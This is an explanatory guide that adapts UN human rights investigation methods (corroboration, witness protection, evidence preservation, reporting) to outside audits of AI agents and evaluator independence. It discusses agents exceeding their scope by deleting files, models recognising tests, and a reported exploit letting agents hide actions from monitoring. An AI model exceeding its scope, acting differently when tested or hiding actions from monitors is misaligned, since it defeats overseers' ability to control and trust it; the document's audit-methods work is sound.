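The plan should list several possible sources for each fact. In OHCHR's example, investigators who want to know about conditions in a prison can ask the ministry for inspection reports, ask the prison staff's union for complaints, interview staff, and search news reports. If the ministry refuses, the other three sources remain. An AI auditor who wants to know how often an agent exceeds its scope when customers use it could likewise plan to ask customers and former employees as well as the developer.

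The UN mission on the Gaza conflict of 2008–2009 investigated 36 incidents and drew on a wide range of sources, including 188 individual interviews, public hearings, medical reports, satellite images, videos and forensic analysis of weapon fragments. When authorities would not cooperate with this mission or a later one on Syria, the investigators met witnesses in neighbouring countries and relied more on official statements and informal contacts.

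Interviews should be private, because witnesses who hear each other may change their accounts, and those who fear retaliation may leave things out. The interviewer first lets the witness tell the story without interruption, then asks specific questions, including how the witness knows each fact. Trauma can cause contradictions, so they do not prove that the witness is lying. If a private interview is impossible, OHCHR advises investigators to consider this when assessing the testimony. The same caution would suit an embedded assessor at OpenAI, because the company chooses which employees Apollo Research can interview.

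Investigators assess the source and the information separately. OHCHR gives the example of a union official who secretly passes on a report about a prison. The investigator rates the official's reliability as medium, because the official has access to confidential information but may be biased. The report seems authentic but may need corroboration. Separate ratings would also help an auditor who receives a leaked memo, because the memo can be genuine even if the employee who leaked it has a grudge, and an honest employee may not know that a memo is forged.

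Inquiries usually give the state some opportunity to respond, but practice varies. They have often sent the state a copy of the report a few days before publication. A few have sent an unedited draft with a deadline for comments, and others have sent nothing, especially when the state did not cooperate. If the government replied to allegations during the inquiry, they usually include its replies in the relevant parts of the report. They also describe their methods and any obstruction they faced.

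### Corroboration

OHCHR advises investigators to look for two other independent and reliable sources for each piece of information. One other source may be enough if the first is a reliable primary source. For example, if a man says that soldiers tortured him, an investigator who sees scars consistent with his account can corroborate it. When no second source exists, as often happens with sexual violence, investigators check whether the details fit what they know about the place and the alleged perpetrators, and whether similar incidents form a pattern.

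Ali and colleagues, the Leiden University team that studied how UN inquiries use digital evidence, describe a stricter rule in recent reports, which divide sources into primary and secondary. Primary sources include witnesses to the event, investigators' own observations and public admissions by the authorities. Secondary sources include second-hand testimony and information from non-governmental organisations (NGOs). A primary source can support a finding if another source of either type corroborates it. Secondary sources alone cannot support a finding, however many agree, because they do not meet the "reasonable grounds to believe" standard.

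If three NGOs report that soldiers burned a village, they may all have spoken to the same person, so their agreement may add little evidence. An account from a villager who saw the soldiers light the fires, supported by one of the NGO reports, could be enough for a finding.

The UN commission on human rights in North Korea, which the government refused to let into the country, shows why an inquiry should not depend on one witness. It heard more than 80 people at public hearings and interviewed over 240 in private. In January 2015, almost a year after the commission reported, its best-known witness, Shin Dong-hyuk, admitted that parts of his published life story were wrong. The commission's chair, Michael Kirby, replied that Shin was one witness among hundreds and that the findings did not rest on his account.

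The table sorts evidence about the hypothetical agent into primary and secondary sources. The classification is an analogy, and some entries are debatable.

| Evidence | Closest category | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's own transcript of a violation | Primary, as a direct observation | A repeat by someone with different test software |
| A customer's log of the agent deleting a file | Primary, once authenticated | Proof of the instructions that the customer gave |
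| A leaked incident record | Primary, once authenticated | Confirmation from the affected customer |
| An employee who read the incident records | Primary for what the records contained, secondary for the incidents | The records themselves |
| A news article that quotes unnamed employees | Secondary | Any primary source |

The auditor should also ask whether the sources could share the same mistake. If six transcripts come from one test program, a bug in that program could have produced all of them. A violation recorded by a customer's own software would be better corroboration than a seventh transcript from the auditor.

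### Investigating Myanmar from outside

The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Myanmar in March 2017. That August, the army began an operation in Rakhine State that drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Myanmar never let the mission enter, so the investigators travelled to Bangladesh and other countries and interviewed 875 victims and eyewitnesses.

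Refugees could describe soldiers setting fire to their villages but could not establish how many villages had burned, so the mission compared satellite images from before and after the reported attacks. It concluded that at least 392 villages, about 40% of all settlements in northern Rakhine, had been partly or completely destroyed. Ethnic Rakhine villages close to burned Rohingya villages were often untouched, which made accidental fires an unlikely explanation.

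Investigators can also use satellite images to check the date in a witness's account. One pair in OHCHR's guide shows a mosque standing on March 8, 2011, and destroyed on March 14. An account that dated the destruction to March 20 would be wrong. The images do not show who destroyed the mosque. An AI auditor who repeats fixed prompts gets similar evidence. A change in the answers shows roughly when the model changed, but not who changed it or why.

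Videos can show who was present, but people can edit them or claim they show a different event. Ali and colleagues report that the Myanmar mission checked videos and photographs against other credible information, including organisations' raw notes and interviews with experts, and sought specialist advice on digital verification. The mission also used the army's own publications. For example, it cited a Facebook post with an official statement by the commander-in-chief as evidence that soldiers could expect to go unpunished. Such evidence is especially useful when access is refused, because the party under investigation published it and can hardly dispute its origin.

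The mission had stronger evidence of what happened than of what commanders had ordered. For much of its account it had no internal military orders, so it inferred planning from the scale of the attacks, their similarity in different places and senior officers' public statements. An auditor cannot infer a developer's knowledge from transcripts in this way, because a model that breaks the same rule in many settings may simply have a consistent fault.

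### Do no harm

OHCHR's first principle for investigators is to do no harm. They cannot guarantee anyone's safety, but nothing they do, or fail to do, should put a witness at greater risk. If the danger to a witness is too great, they should look for the same information elsewhere or go without it.

A witness's consent has to be specific. Someone may agree to let a report describe an event but not name them, or to let local NGOs see the testimony but not the authorities. Investigators store names separately from interview notes and limit who can read either. They also check whether the information itself would identify the source, since removing the name does not help if only one person could have known a detail.

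An AI auditor should take similar care with insiders. OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers over alleged information sharing, so employees have reason to worry about talking to outsiders. If only five people received an internal memo, quoting it could expose the person who leaked it. The auditor might instead use the memo to design a test that reproduces the behaviour it describes, then publish the results without mentioning the memo. Someone investigating an atrocity rarely has this option.

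An oddly specific test can reveal a source. If an auditor suddenly tests an obscure combination of tools, the developer might infer that someone told the auditor about an internal incident. Testing several similar combinations, or waiting until a customer reports the same problem, would make that harder to infer.

Investigators may also become targets. In January 2026, Imran Ahmed's campaign group published a study of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Saturday Rewind* that Ahmed and his group had faced lawsuits and pressure from Musk and the Trump administration over the previous three years. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had also sanctioned Ahmed over an earlier study of hate speech on X. An auditor who expects a dispute should therefore store copies of the evidence with an organisation in another country.

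### The Berkeley Protocol and API transcripts

Much of the evidence in modern inquiries comes from the internet, where posts can disappear within hours. The standard guide to collecting it is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), by OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center. It divides an investigation into six phases, which investigators may repeat as they find new leads. The last column of the table adapts these phases to API audits, which the Protocol does not cover.

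| Phase | What investigators do online | Equivalent in an API audit |
|---|---|---|
| Online inquiry | Search for material and monitor chosen sources | Run the planned tasks, and search for customers' reports of similar behaviour |
| Preliminary assessment | Check whether an item is relevant, apparently reliable, safe to collect and likely to disappear | Decide which outside reports to keep; keep every test run |
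| Collection | Capture the item with its surrounding information | Save each full request and response |
| Preservation | Store the item so that it stays intact and easy to find | Keep a read-only original and work from copies |
| Verification | Evaluate the source and the content | Check the model name, the tools and the completeness of the transcript |
| Investigative analysis | Interpret the material and identify gaps | Count violations and decide what to test next |

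The two kinds of evidence differ most at the second phase. Online investigators try not to collect more than they need, partly to protect people's privacy. An auditor measuring a rate has to keep the uneventful runs as well as the violations, because the rate depends on both.

**Capture.** The Protocol's minimum for using a web page as evidence in court is the page's address, its source code and an image of the full page. Ideally, investigators should also record who collected the page, when, from which IP address and under what online identity, using a computer whose clock they have synchronised with a time server. For an API response, the nearest equivalents of the address, source code and image are the address the auditor sent the request to, the raw request and response, and a readable transcript made from them. The auditor should remove the account's secret key from the raw files before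 sharing them, since anyone who has the key can use the account.

A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if the text does. If the auditor stores a hash of each transcript, anyone can later recalculate it and confirm that the file is the same.

Separate hashes would not reveal that an auditor had deleted an inconvenient run. For this, the auditor can link them. If *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the transcripts in order, and *H* is the hash function, then

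*h*₁ = *H*(*t*₁), and *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *t*ᵢ) for every later run.

Each value depends on all the transcripts so far. If the auditor publishes *h*₃,₀₀₀ on the day the last run finishes and later removes run 1,412, the recomputed final value will no longer match the published one. Publishing a value each day would also make it harder to rewrite the record before the last run finishes.

A hash proves only that a file has not changed since someone hashed it. A dishonest auditor could invent a transcript and then hash it. Many APIs return an identifier with each response, which the developer could use to find its own copy of the response. If the developer calls a transcript fake but will not check the identifier, its denial deserves little weight. The auditor can also ask an observer from another organisation to watch or repeat some of the runs.

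A **chain of custody** is a record of everyone who has held the evidence and what they did with it. UN investigators normally photograph physical objects instead of taking them, but they can collect an object that might otherwise be lost, documenting how they handle, move and store it. For API transcripts, the record should state who ran the tests, where the original files went, who copied them and which program converted them into readable form. If that program drops failed tool requests, a reader of the converted transcripts might conclude that the agent never tried to open a forbidden file, when the original would show that it tried and failed.

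### When the state holds the evidence

A government that makes someone disappear usually controls the records that would prove it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights dealt with this problem in *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988). Manfredo Velásquez, a student, disappeared in 1981. Witnesses described armed men in civilian clothes seizing him in a Tegucigalpa car park, but nobody could produce an arrest order or a record of his detention.

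The court first found that Honduras had carried out or tolerated a practice of disappearances between 1981 and 1984, when 100 to 150 people vanished, often in similar circumstances. It then found enough circumstantial evidence to connect Velásquez's case to that practice. It held that a state cannot defend itself by citing a lack of evidence that the claimant could not have obtained without the state's help. The court could also treat the government's silence or evasive answers as acceptance of the allegations, unless the record or the law indicated otherwise.

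This is more generous than the US federal rule on lost electronic evidence, because the claimants did not have to show that Honduras had destroyed anything.

The same court limited this approach in *Fairén Garbi and Solís Corrales v. Honduras* (1989), a case about two Costa Ricans who vanished in December 1981 while travelling through the region. The court again accepted that Honduras had a practice of disappearances, but it did not hold Honduras responsible because the evidence conflicted on whether the two travellers had already left for Guatemala. Evidence of a practice and a government's failure to cooperate were not enough without evidence linking Honduras to the particular case.

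Other courts have been more cautious. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, Serbia supplied the minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, and Bosnia wanted the full text. The International Court of Justice did not order Serbia to produce it, and did not hold the redactions against Serbia in its 2007 judgment.

These rules apply to states that have accepted legal obligations and taken part in a court case. A developer has no general duty to answer an uninvited auditor, and it may refuse a request for logs because they contain customers' private files. Any inference from a refusal is weaker the more often an innocent developer would also refuse.

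Suppose an auditor thinks a developer's claim is equally likely to be true or false. The auditor estimates that a developer with damaging logs would refuse to release them 90% of the time, and one with reassuring logs 60% of the time. A refusal is then only weak evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 60%. If the auditor asked only for the total number of violations, which would expose no customer and few secrets, a developer with reassuring logs might refuse just 20% of the time. If one with damaging logs would still refuse 90% of the time, a refusal would raise the probability to about 82%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a narrow request is more useful than a request for the full logs.

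Even a strong inference could support only a finding that the logs probably contain more violations than the developer claims. It could not establish the missing number.

### Investigations of technology companies

The Myanmar mission also examined Facebook, which many people in the country used as their main source of online information. In its 2018 report, the mission called the company's response to hate speech slow and ineffective, though it noted recent improvement. It asked Facebook for data on how hate speech had spread in Myanmar, and regretted that the company could not provide figures for individual countries. The mission said those figures were needed to judge whether the response was adequate.

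The mission got direct evidence of how Facebook's reporting system worked when it reported a post that targeted a human rights defender for supposedly helping the investigators. It reported the post four times through the ordinary system, and each time Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules. Facebook removed the post several weeks later, after the mission went through a contact at the company. The four reports showed that the system could miss an obvious threat, but not how often this happened.

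In August 2018, on the day the mission published its main findings, Facebook removed accounts and pages linked to Myanmar's military and said it was preserving the data. A separate UN body began collecting evidence for possible prosecutions, and in August 2020 its head said publicly that Facebook had not yet handed over the material the body had requested. Facebook supplied a first set later that month. The public complaint may have helped, although the timing alone does not prove it.

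The Gambia brought a genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in 2019. In 2020, it sought the same kind of material by asking a US federal court to order Facebook to disclose records about Myanmar officials and their accounts. Facebook objected that the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, prohibited it from disclosing users' communications. A magistrate judge ruled largely for The Gambia in September 2021, but in December a district judge overturned the part of the order that covered private communications. A company that preserves evidence of serious crimes can therefore be legally barred from releasing some of it to a foreign government.

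**Tests with automated accounts.** For its 2023 report *Driven into Darkness*, Amnesty International studied TikTok without data from the company. It worked with two technical organisations to create more than 30 automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the US. Some of the accounts simulated an interest in videos about mental health. After five to six hours on the platform, almost half of the videos TikTok recommended to these accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the share for accounts with no such interest.

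This is close to a black-box audit. The comparison accounts make the study much stronger by separating the effect of the user's interest from the general mix of videos on TikTok. The accounts could not show how many real teenagers saw such feeds or what the company knew about the effect.

On December 29, 2025, xAI gave users of X a feature that let Grok edit posted images, and many of them used it to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate investigated by sampling Grok's public outputs instead of using test accounts. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that the feature produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

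The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million Grok generated in that period. An AI classifier with a reported accuracy of 95% labelled the images, according to El Español's *Grok habría generado 3 millones de fotos sexualizadas de mujeres* (2026). People reviewed the results for images of minors to confirm that the person shown was clearly under 18. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts.

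| Type of image | Count in the sample of 20,000 | Estimated total | Approximate 95% range from sampling error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of adults or children | 12,995 | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised images of likely children | 101 | 23,338 | 19,000 to 28,000 |

The ranges in the last column, calculated from the counts, show that the published totals are less precise than they look, particularly the one for children. Classifier errors matter little for the larger total. If the classifier were wrong 5% of the time in each direction, the corrected total would be about 3.1 million. For images of children, false alarms at that rate would have flagged about 1,000 images in the sample, ten times the number the group counted. Human review was therefore essential, but it could not recover images the classifier had missed, so the true number may be higher.

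The larger total also depends on the definition of "sexualised". The researchers counted photorealistic images of people in underwear, swimwear or revealing clothing, as well as more explicit ones. They did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, so they could not tell whether a photograph was sexualised before Grok edited it, or whether the person had consented. The 3 million figure is good evidence of how many images met the definition, but not a count of people whom users undressed without permission.

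The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, close to the group's figure of almost 2 million over 11 days. The Independent calls the newspaper's analysis separate, while Klasfeld describes the Times story as based on the group's research. If the newspaper and the group shared data, their agreement would be weaker corroboration than it appears.

The researchers could measure what users received because Grok had posted the images publicly. Most agents work privately, so outsiders cannot sample their tasks this way. The group used test accounts for a later study of ChatGPT. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that the accounts belonged to fictional 13-year-olds and that the share of harmful responses rose to 82% after the researchers disguised risky prompts. That figure describes the prompts they chose, and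 the share of harmful answers that real teenagers receive could be very different.

**Evidence beyond outputs.** Neither type of study shows how a developer trained its model. Amnesty International's *Unlawful by design* (2026) argues that generative AI systems built on unlawful web scraping conflict with human rights law. A sample of outputs could not settle that question, which depends on how companies collected the data and what the law allows. In a proposed class action, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that xAI further trains Grok on the abusive images it generates, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Grok's outputs could show that it generates such images, but proving that xAI trains on them would require evidence from inside the company.

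### Selection bias and uneven rigour

Human rights investigators see only the evidence that reaches them. People in exile may be safer to interview than those who stayed behind, but they may have had different experiences. Inquiries that choose incidents partly by access to information can also overlook places where the perpetrators left little evidence. The Myanmar mission selected some witnesses at random, which reduced the risk of hearing only from people activists had recommended, but it could not interview a random sample of everyone in Rakhine.

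OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center warn that women, older people, minorities and people in rural areas may have less access to phones and the internet, so online evidence is less likely to include their experiences. A woman who shares a phone with male relatives may not use it to discuss sexual violence. Violence in private is also less likely to be filmed than a public eviction. Someone who counts online videos could therefore conclude that evictions are common and rape is rare when the opposite is true.

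Reports about AI agents probably have similar biases. A software company that keeps detailed logs will notice when an agent changes the wrong file, while a small business may never find out. Customers are also more likely to post about a dramatic failure than about a minor one. The auditor can use such reports to find types of violation worth testing, but not to estimate how common each type is.

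The rigour of UN inquiries also varies. Ali and colleagues found that reports seldom explain how investigators authenticated videos. In one case, the 2019 mission on protests in the occupied Palestinian territory said only that it had "authenticated" a video. One of its members said that about 95% of the videos it used came from social media. Readers cannot assess the checks on such material without knowing what they were. Ali and colleagues also found it unclear whether a Facebook post by an official counts as a public admission, and so as primary evidence.

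Missing access can also affect the conclusions. Israel refused to cooperate with the UN mission on the Gaza conflict, and the mission's 2009 report accused Israeli forces of deliberately attacking civilians. In 2011 the mission's chair, Richard Goldstone, wrote in the Washington Post that the report would have been different if he had known what he had since learned, partly from Israeli military investigations. The other three members publicly rejected his reassessment and stood by the report. The dispute shows that findings about intent are especially vulnerable to evidence that the accused party releases later, although it does not prove that the original findings were wrong.

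An auditor can reduce that risk by separating what the transcripts show from any explanation of it. If the developer later releases logs showing that a faulty tool description caused the agent's violations, the auditor's count of violations would still stand, but a claim that the developer had knowingly released a dangerous agent might not.

### Repeating a test and reconstructing an event

Human rights investigators cannot observe a past massacre or vary its conditions, so they have to reconstruct it from memories and traces. An AI auditor can send the same prompt hundreds of times, change one word and measure the difference. If two auditors disagree about whether a model breaks a rule, they can both test it. Being able to repeat and vary tests is a large advantage, and it makes corroboration less important for claims about what a model can do.

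The advantage disappears when the claim is about a past event. If an agent deleted a customer's files last March, rerunning the task today may produce a different result by chance or because the developer has changed the model. Even if the agent deletes the files again, that shows only that it could have done so in March. The auditor needs the kinds of evidence human rights investigators use: the customer's logs, backups from before and after the deletion, messages from the time, and people who saw what happened. Once a model is retired, every remaining question about it is about the past, unless someone has kept a working copy.

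Repetition can also give false confidence. If a model recognises the auditor's test, ten thousand queries would only repeat the same error. Evidence from ordinary use is valuable because it does not depend on the test. For example, the auditor's prompts could not have caused an incident that a customer experienced before the audit began.

In the running example, the auditor found six violations in 3,000 runs. This casts doubt on the developer's claim of under 1 in 1,000 but doesn't refute it. The auditor could ask customers to share their logs. Suppose five companies provide records of 40,000 tasks in total, with 70 violations. The rate is 0.175%, and if the tasks were independent, the 95% range would be about 0.14% to 0.22%, which is above the developer's limit of 0.1%.

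But companies that have had trouble with the agent are more likely to volunteer, so that rate may be too high. The auditor would do better to invite companies before they have searched their logs, ask for every task in a fixed period, and report how many companies refused. The auditor should also check whether one company accounts for most of the violations. If 60 of the 70 came from one firm with unusual instructions, and the other four firms supplied 32,000 of the tasks, those four would have a violation rate of about 0.03% (10 in 32,000), well within the developer's claim.

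## Reporting the findings

If the auditor published only the total number of violations in the five companies' logs, readers could not tell whether most of them came from a single company. An audit report needs to explain how the auditor got each number in enough detail for readers to notice a problem like this.

### What a reader needs

| What to report | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
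| Claim tested | Fewer than 1 violation in 1,000 agent tasks, with the auditor's own counting rule |
| Access obtained and refused | An ordinary API account with safety filters on; the developer declined to share its test tasks or its count of violations in customer logs |
| Model version and dates | The name requested, the name returned, the first and last dates, and the results of checks for changes |
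| Sampling | 3,000 different tasks, drawn at random within each type and run once each |
| Elicitation effort | The instructions, simulated tools, settings and step limit |
| Uncertainty | The 95% range, its assumptions, and the runs lost to errors or filters |
| Funding | Who paid for staff and API calls, and any other ties to the developer |
| The developer's part | Whether it knew of the audit, saw a draft or asked for changes |
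| Expiry | The changes to the model that would make the finding out of date |

The funding entry should cover non-cash support as well as fees, because a statement that the auditor took no money can be true but incomplete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report on the Hugging Face attack, discloses that METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits.

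An expiry entry is useful because a developer can change a model within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when a key assumption no longer holds.

### Reporting standards and how often reports meet them

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on 25 earlier works to propose a template for reporting any AI audit. The template has six parts: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout.

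Researchers scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025. All 20 described at least partly what the evaluators tested and how. Only seven specified the evaluators' access or resources, three gave any details of how evaluators were selected, their contracts or their conflicts of interest, and none stated when its findings would go out of date. Developers wrote 13 of the reports. Of the seven by outside evaluators, three received some credit for describing access, and none received any for explaining how the evaluators were chosen or paid.

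These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. A report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and justifying that decision. Reporting has since improved in some places. METR's 2026 reports, for example, describe its terms with OpenAI in detail. But few rules require such openness. Of the 21 governance frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two called for reports to disclose access and resources.

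STREAM is a narrower standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin and colleagues list 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. They say that developers' reports often lack the information outsiders need to vouch for a test's quality. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports with the standard, but all three predate STREAM, so the comparison cannot show whether developers follow it.

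AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers evaluators' working conditions. SecureBio disclosed under AEF-1 that it had less time than agreed to test OpenAI's Astra. This helps readers weigh SecureBio's findings, but one disclosure doesn't show how often other evaluators meet the standard.

The Audit Cards template fits the audit of 3,000 runs best because it applies to any kind of test. Staufer and colleagues accept that full reporting could burden small organisations, but an auditor who has logged every call will already have most of the technical information.

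### Matching the wording to the evidence

Many overstatements come from a single word, such as "cannot" where the evidence supports only "did not".

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| One verified transcript of a forbidden deletion | The agent can delete a file outside its folder | The agent often deletes such files |
| No violations in 100 runs | The agent committed no violations in 100 runs, and the true rate could be as high as about 3% | The agent stays within its scope |
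| A low score on a capability test | The model failed these tasks with these tools and this budget | The model cannot do these tasks |
| Different outputs from two accounts | The accounts received different outputs under the same model name | The developer deceived the auditor |
| A refusal to release a count of violations | The developer declined to release the count | The developer is hiding violations |

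METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of how to report an inconclusive result. METR did not call any of its time-horizon estimates robust, and it separately judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgement partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. A reader who distrusts those scores can discount the judgement without rejecting METR's own measurements.

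Here are three possible findings for the running example. They assume that the auditor drew the tasks independently from a defined population and that software checked every tool request for violations.

**No violations in 3,000 runs**

> The agent did not exceed its scope in any of 3,000 runs. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is just under 0.1%, which narrowly supports the developer's claim for tasks of this kind. The runs used simulated tools, with the developer's safety filters on. The result does not show that the agent never exceeds its scope, or that it behaves equally well when it does not suspect a test.

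**Nine violations in 3,000 runs**

> The agent exceeded its scope in nine of 3,000 runs, or 0.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.14% to 0.57%, which contradicts the developer's claim of under 0.1% for tasks of this kind. The developer has not published its tasks or its rule for counting violations, so its figure may be correct for a different mix of tasks. The result does not show whether the developer knew of the problem.

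**A test stopped when the developer changed the model**

The auditor planned 3,000 runs but stopped after 1,800, when the API began returning the name of a newer model. The agent exceeded its scope in four of the 1,800 runs, or 0.22%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.06% to 0.57%, so the test neither supports nor contradicts the developer's claim. The finding applies only to the earlier model.

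In the third case, if the developer knew of the audit, the report should also give the date the developer learned of it. A change made the day after the developer saw the results would be worth mentioning, although the timing alone would not prove a motive.

### The developer's right to reply

Before publishing, the auditor should send the developer the findings and the supporting evidence, with a deadline for comments. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors but no undue influence over the conclusions. This is fair to the developer, and it improves the audit because the developer may know about a fault that the auditor cannot see.

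The Hugging Face investigators benefited in this way. They first thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a project stage, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They had also told OpenAI about gaps in the data, and OpenAI then provided more complete transcripts.

The auditor has to distinguish corrections from disagreements. If the developer replies that its own tests found a lower rate, that is a disagreement, and the auditor can publish it beside the finding. If the developer replies that the auditor's simulated file tool gave the agent the wrong folder name, that is a proposed correction, and the auditor can check it against the log. If this fault caused three of the nine violations, the remaining six would be too few to contradict the developer's claim.

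It is safer to finish every run before sending the developer the draft, since the developer could change the model in response. After publication, the auditor should date each correction and keep the original version available. Only five of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored let the public give feedback or request corrections.

### Delaying or withholding details

Some findings could help an attacker. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the company about a flaw privately and publishes once the company has had time to fix it. METR and Redwood Research finished their review of OpenAI's agent monitoring on August 11, 2026, and published a summary on October 22. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, they had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability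 that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The auditor should set a publication date when first reporting a flaw. Otherwise, a developer could postpone publication indefinitely by saying the fix is not ready. Software security researchers commonly allow about 90 days.

A few details may need to stay private even after a fix. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default, so that others can judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that the Canadian proposal still allows evaluators to withhold weapons-related or cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks. Withholding this information prevents misuse and keeps test questions out of a future model's training data.

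Most of the 3,000 transcripts would pose no such danger. If one sentence reliably made the agent delete other people's files, the auditor could publish the violation rate, withhold the sentence and tell readers about the omission. A second evaluator could receive the sentence in confidence and repeat the test.

### The dispute over control of publication

Developers may also want to withhold information for commercial reasons. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both were still asking for strict editorial control on October 5,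 because the companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. By October 8, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and decisions about what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

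Reuters saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but their effect depends on what counts as confidential. In contract excerpts published in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), confidential information includes all outputs of unreleased models and any work evaluators produce with those models. The excerpts also require OpenAI's written approval before publication. Under these terms, an evaluator would need permission to publish even a violation rate before the model's release.

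METR's account of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation shows how such a clause can work in practice. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But METR told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned them for this reason not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Reuters' account of the October talks relies on anonymous sources, but METR's statement and the published excerpts confirm that OpenAI already had considerable power over publication.

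Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation.

### Redactions and the November agreements

In the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The evaluators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the evaluators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some quantitative details and part of an agent's name.

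According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The evaluators also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They admit that they feared discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting. They stand by their conclusions but may have softened some of the language.

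The terms for other work with OpenAI have varied.

| Work | Limits on publication | What evaluators can tell readers about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's monitoring review, October | A broad summary of a 61-page private report, which OpenAI could redact | They could not independently disclose redactions |
| Apollo Research's embedded assessment, agreed in November | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
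| Transluce's embedded assessment, agreed in November | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | It has disclosed the restriction |

Apollo's agreement most clearly addresses the October dispute. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. UA.News reports that the conclusions will be independent, but that OpenAI can limit how much of the supporting evidence Apollo shows.

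Apollo faces an extra restriction on publishing evidence from staff. If an employee reports that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo must get formal confirmation from OpenAI or establish this independently before publishing it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to the terms thezvi quotes. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October argue that the embedded programme's structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal reduces that risk, though readers might learn only that something was missing.

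The agreements settled only part of the dispute. Apollo has better terms than METR and Redwood had in their monitoring review. But Transluce cannot publish its results on internal models, and neither agreement binds Anthropic. In September, Anthropic said it was still working out how Faculty, the Accenture business that will be its first embedded evaluator, would report its findings.

### Judging a redacted report

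An outsider can judge a redacted report by asking:

- Could the auditor freely disclose that material was missing, and explain why?
- Do the redactions have visible marks, with a description of what each one removed?
- Does enough evidence remain to support the main conclusions? For a violation rate, this means at least the number of runs, the number of violations and the counting rule.
- Did the developer's comments change any conclusions?
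- Which important questions did the agreed scope exclude?
- Has a regulator or another evaluator with no stake in the result read the full version?

The Hugging Face report does fairly well on the first two questions. It is weaker on the third, because readers cannot examine most of the raw transcripts and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The public summary of the monitoring review fails the first question. It is still good evidence that the flaws it describes existed, because OpenAI confirmed patching them, but it is not evidence that the evaluators found nothing else.
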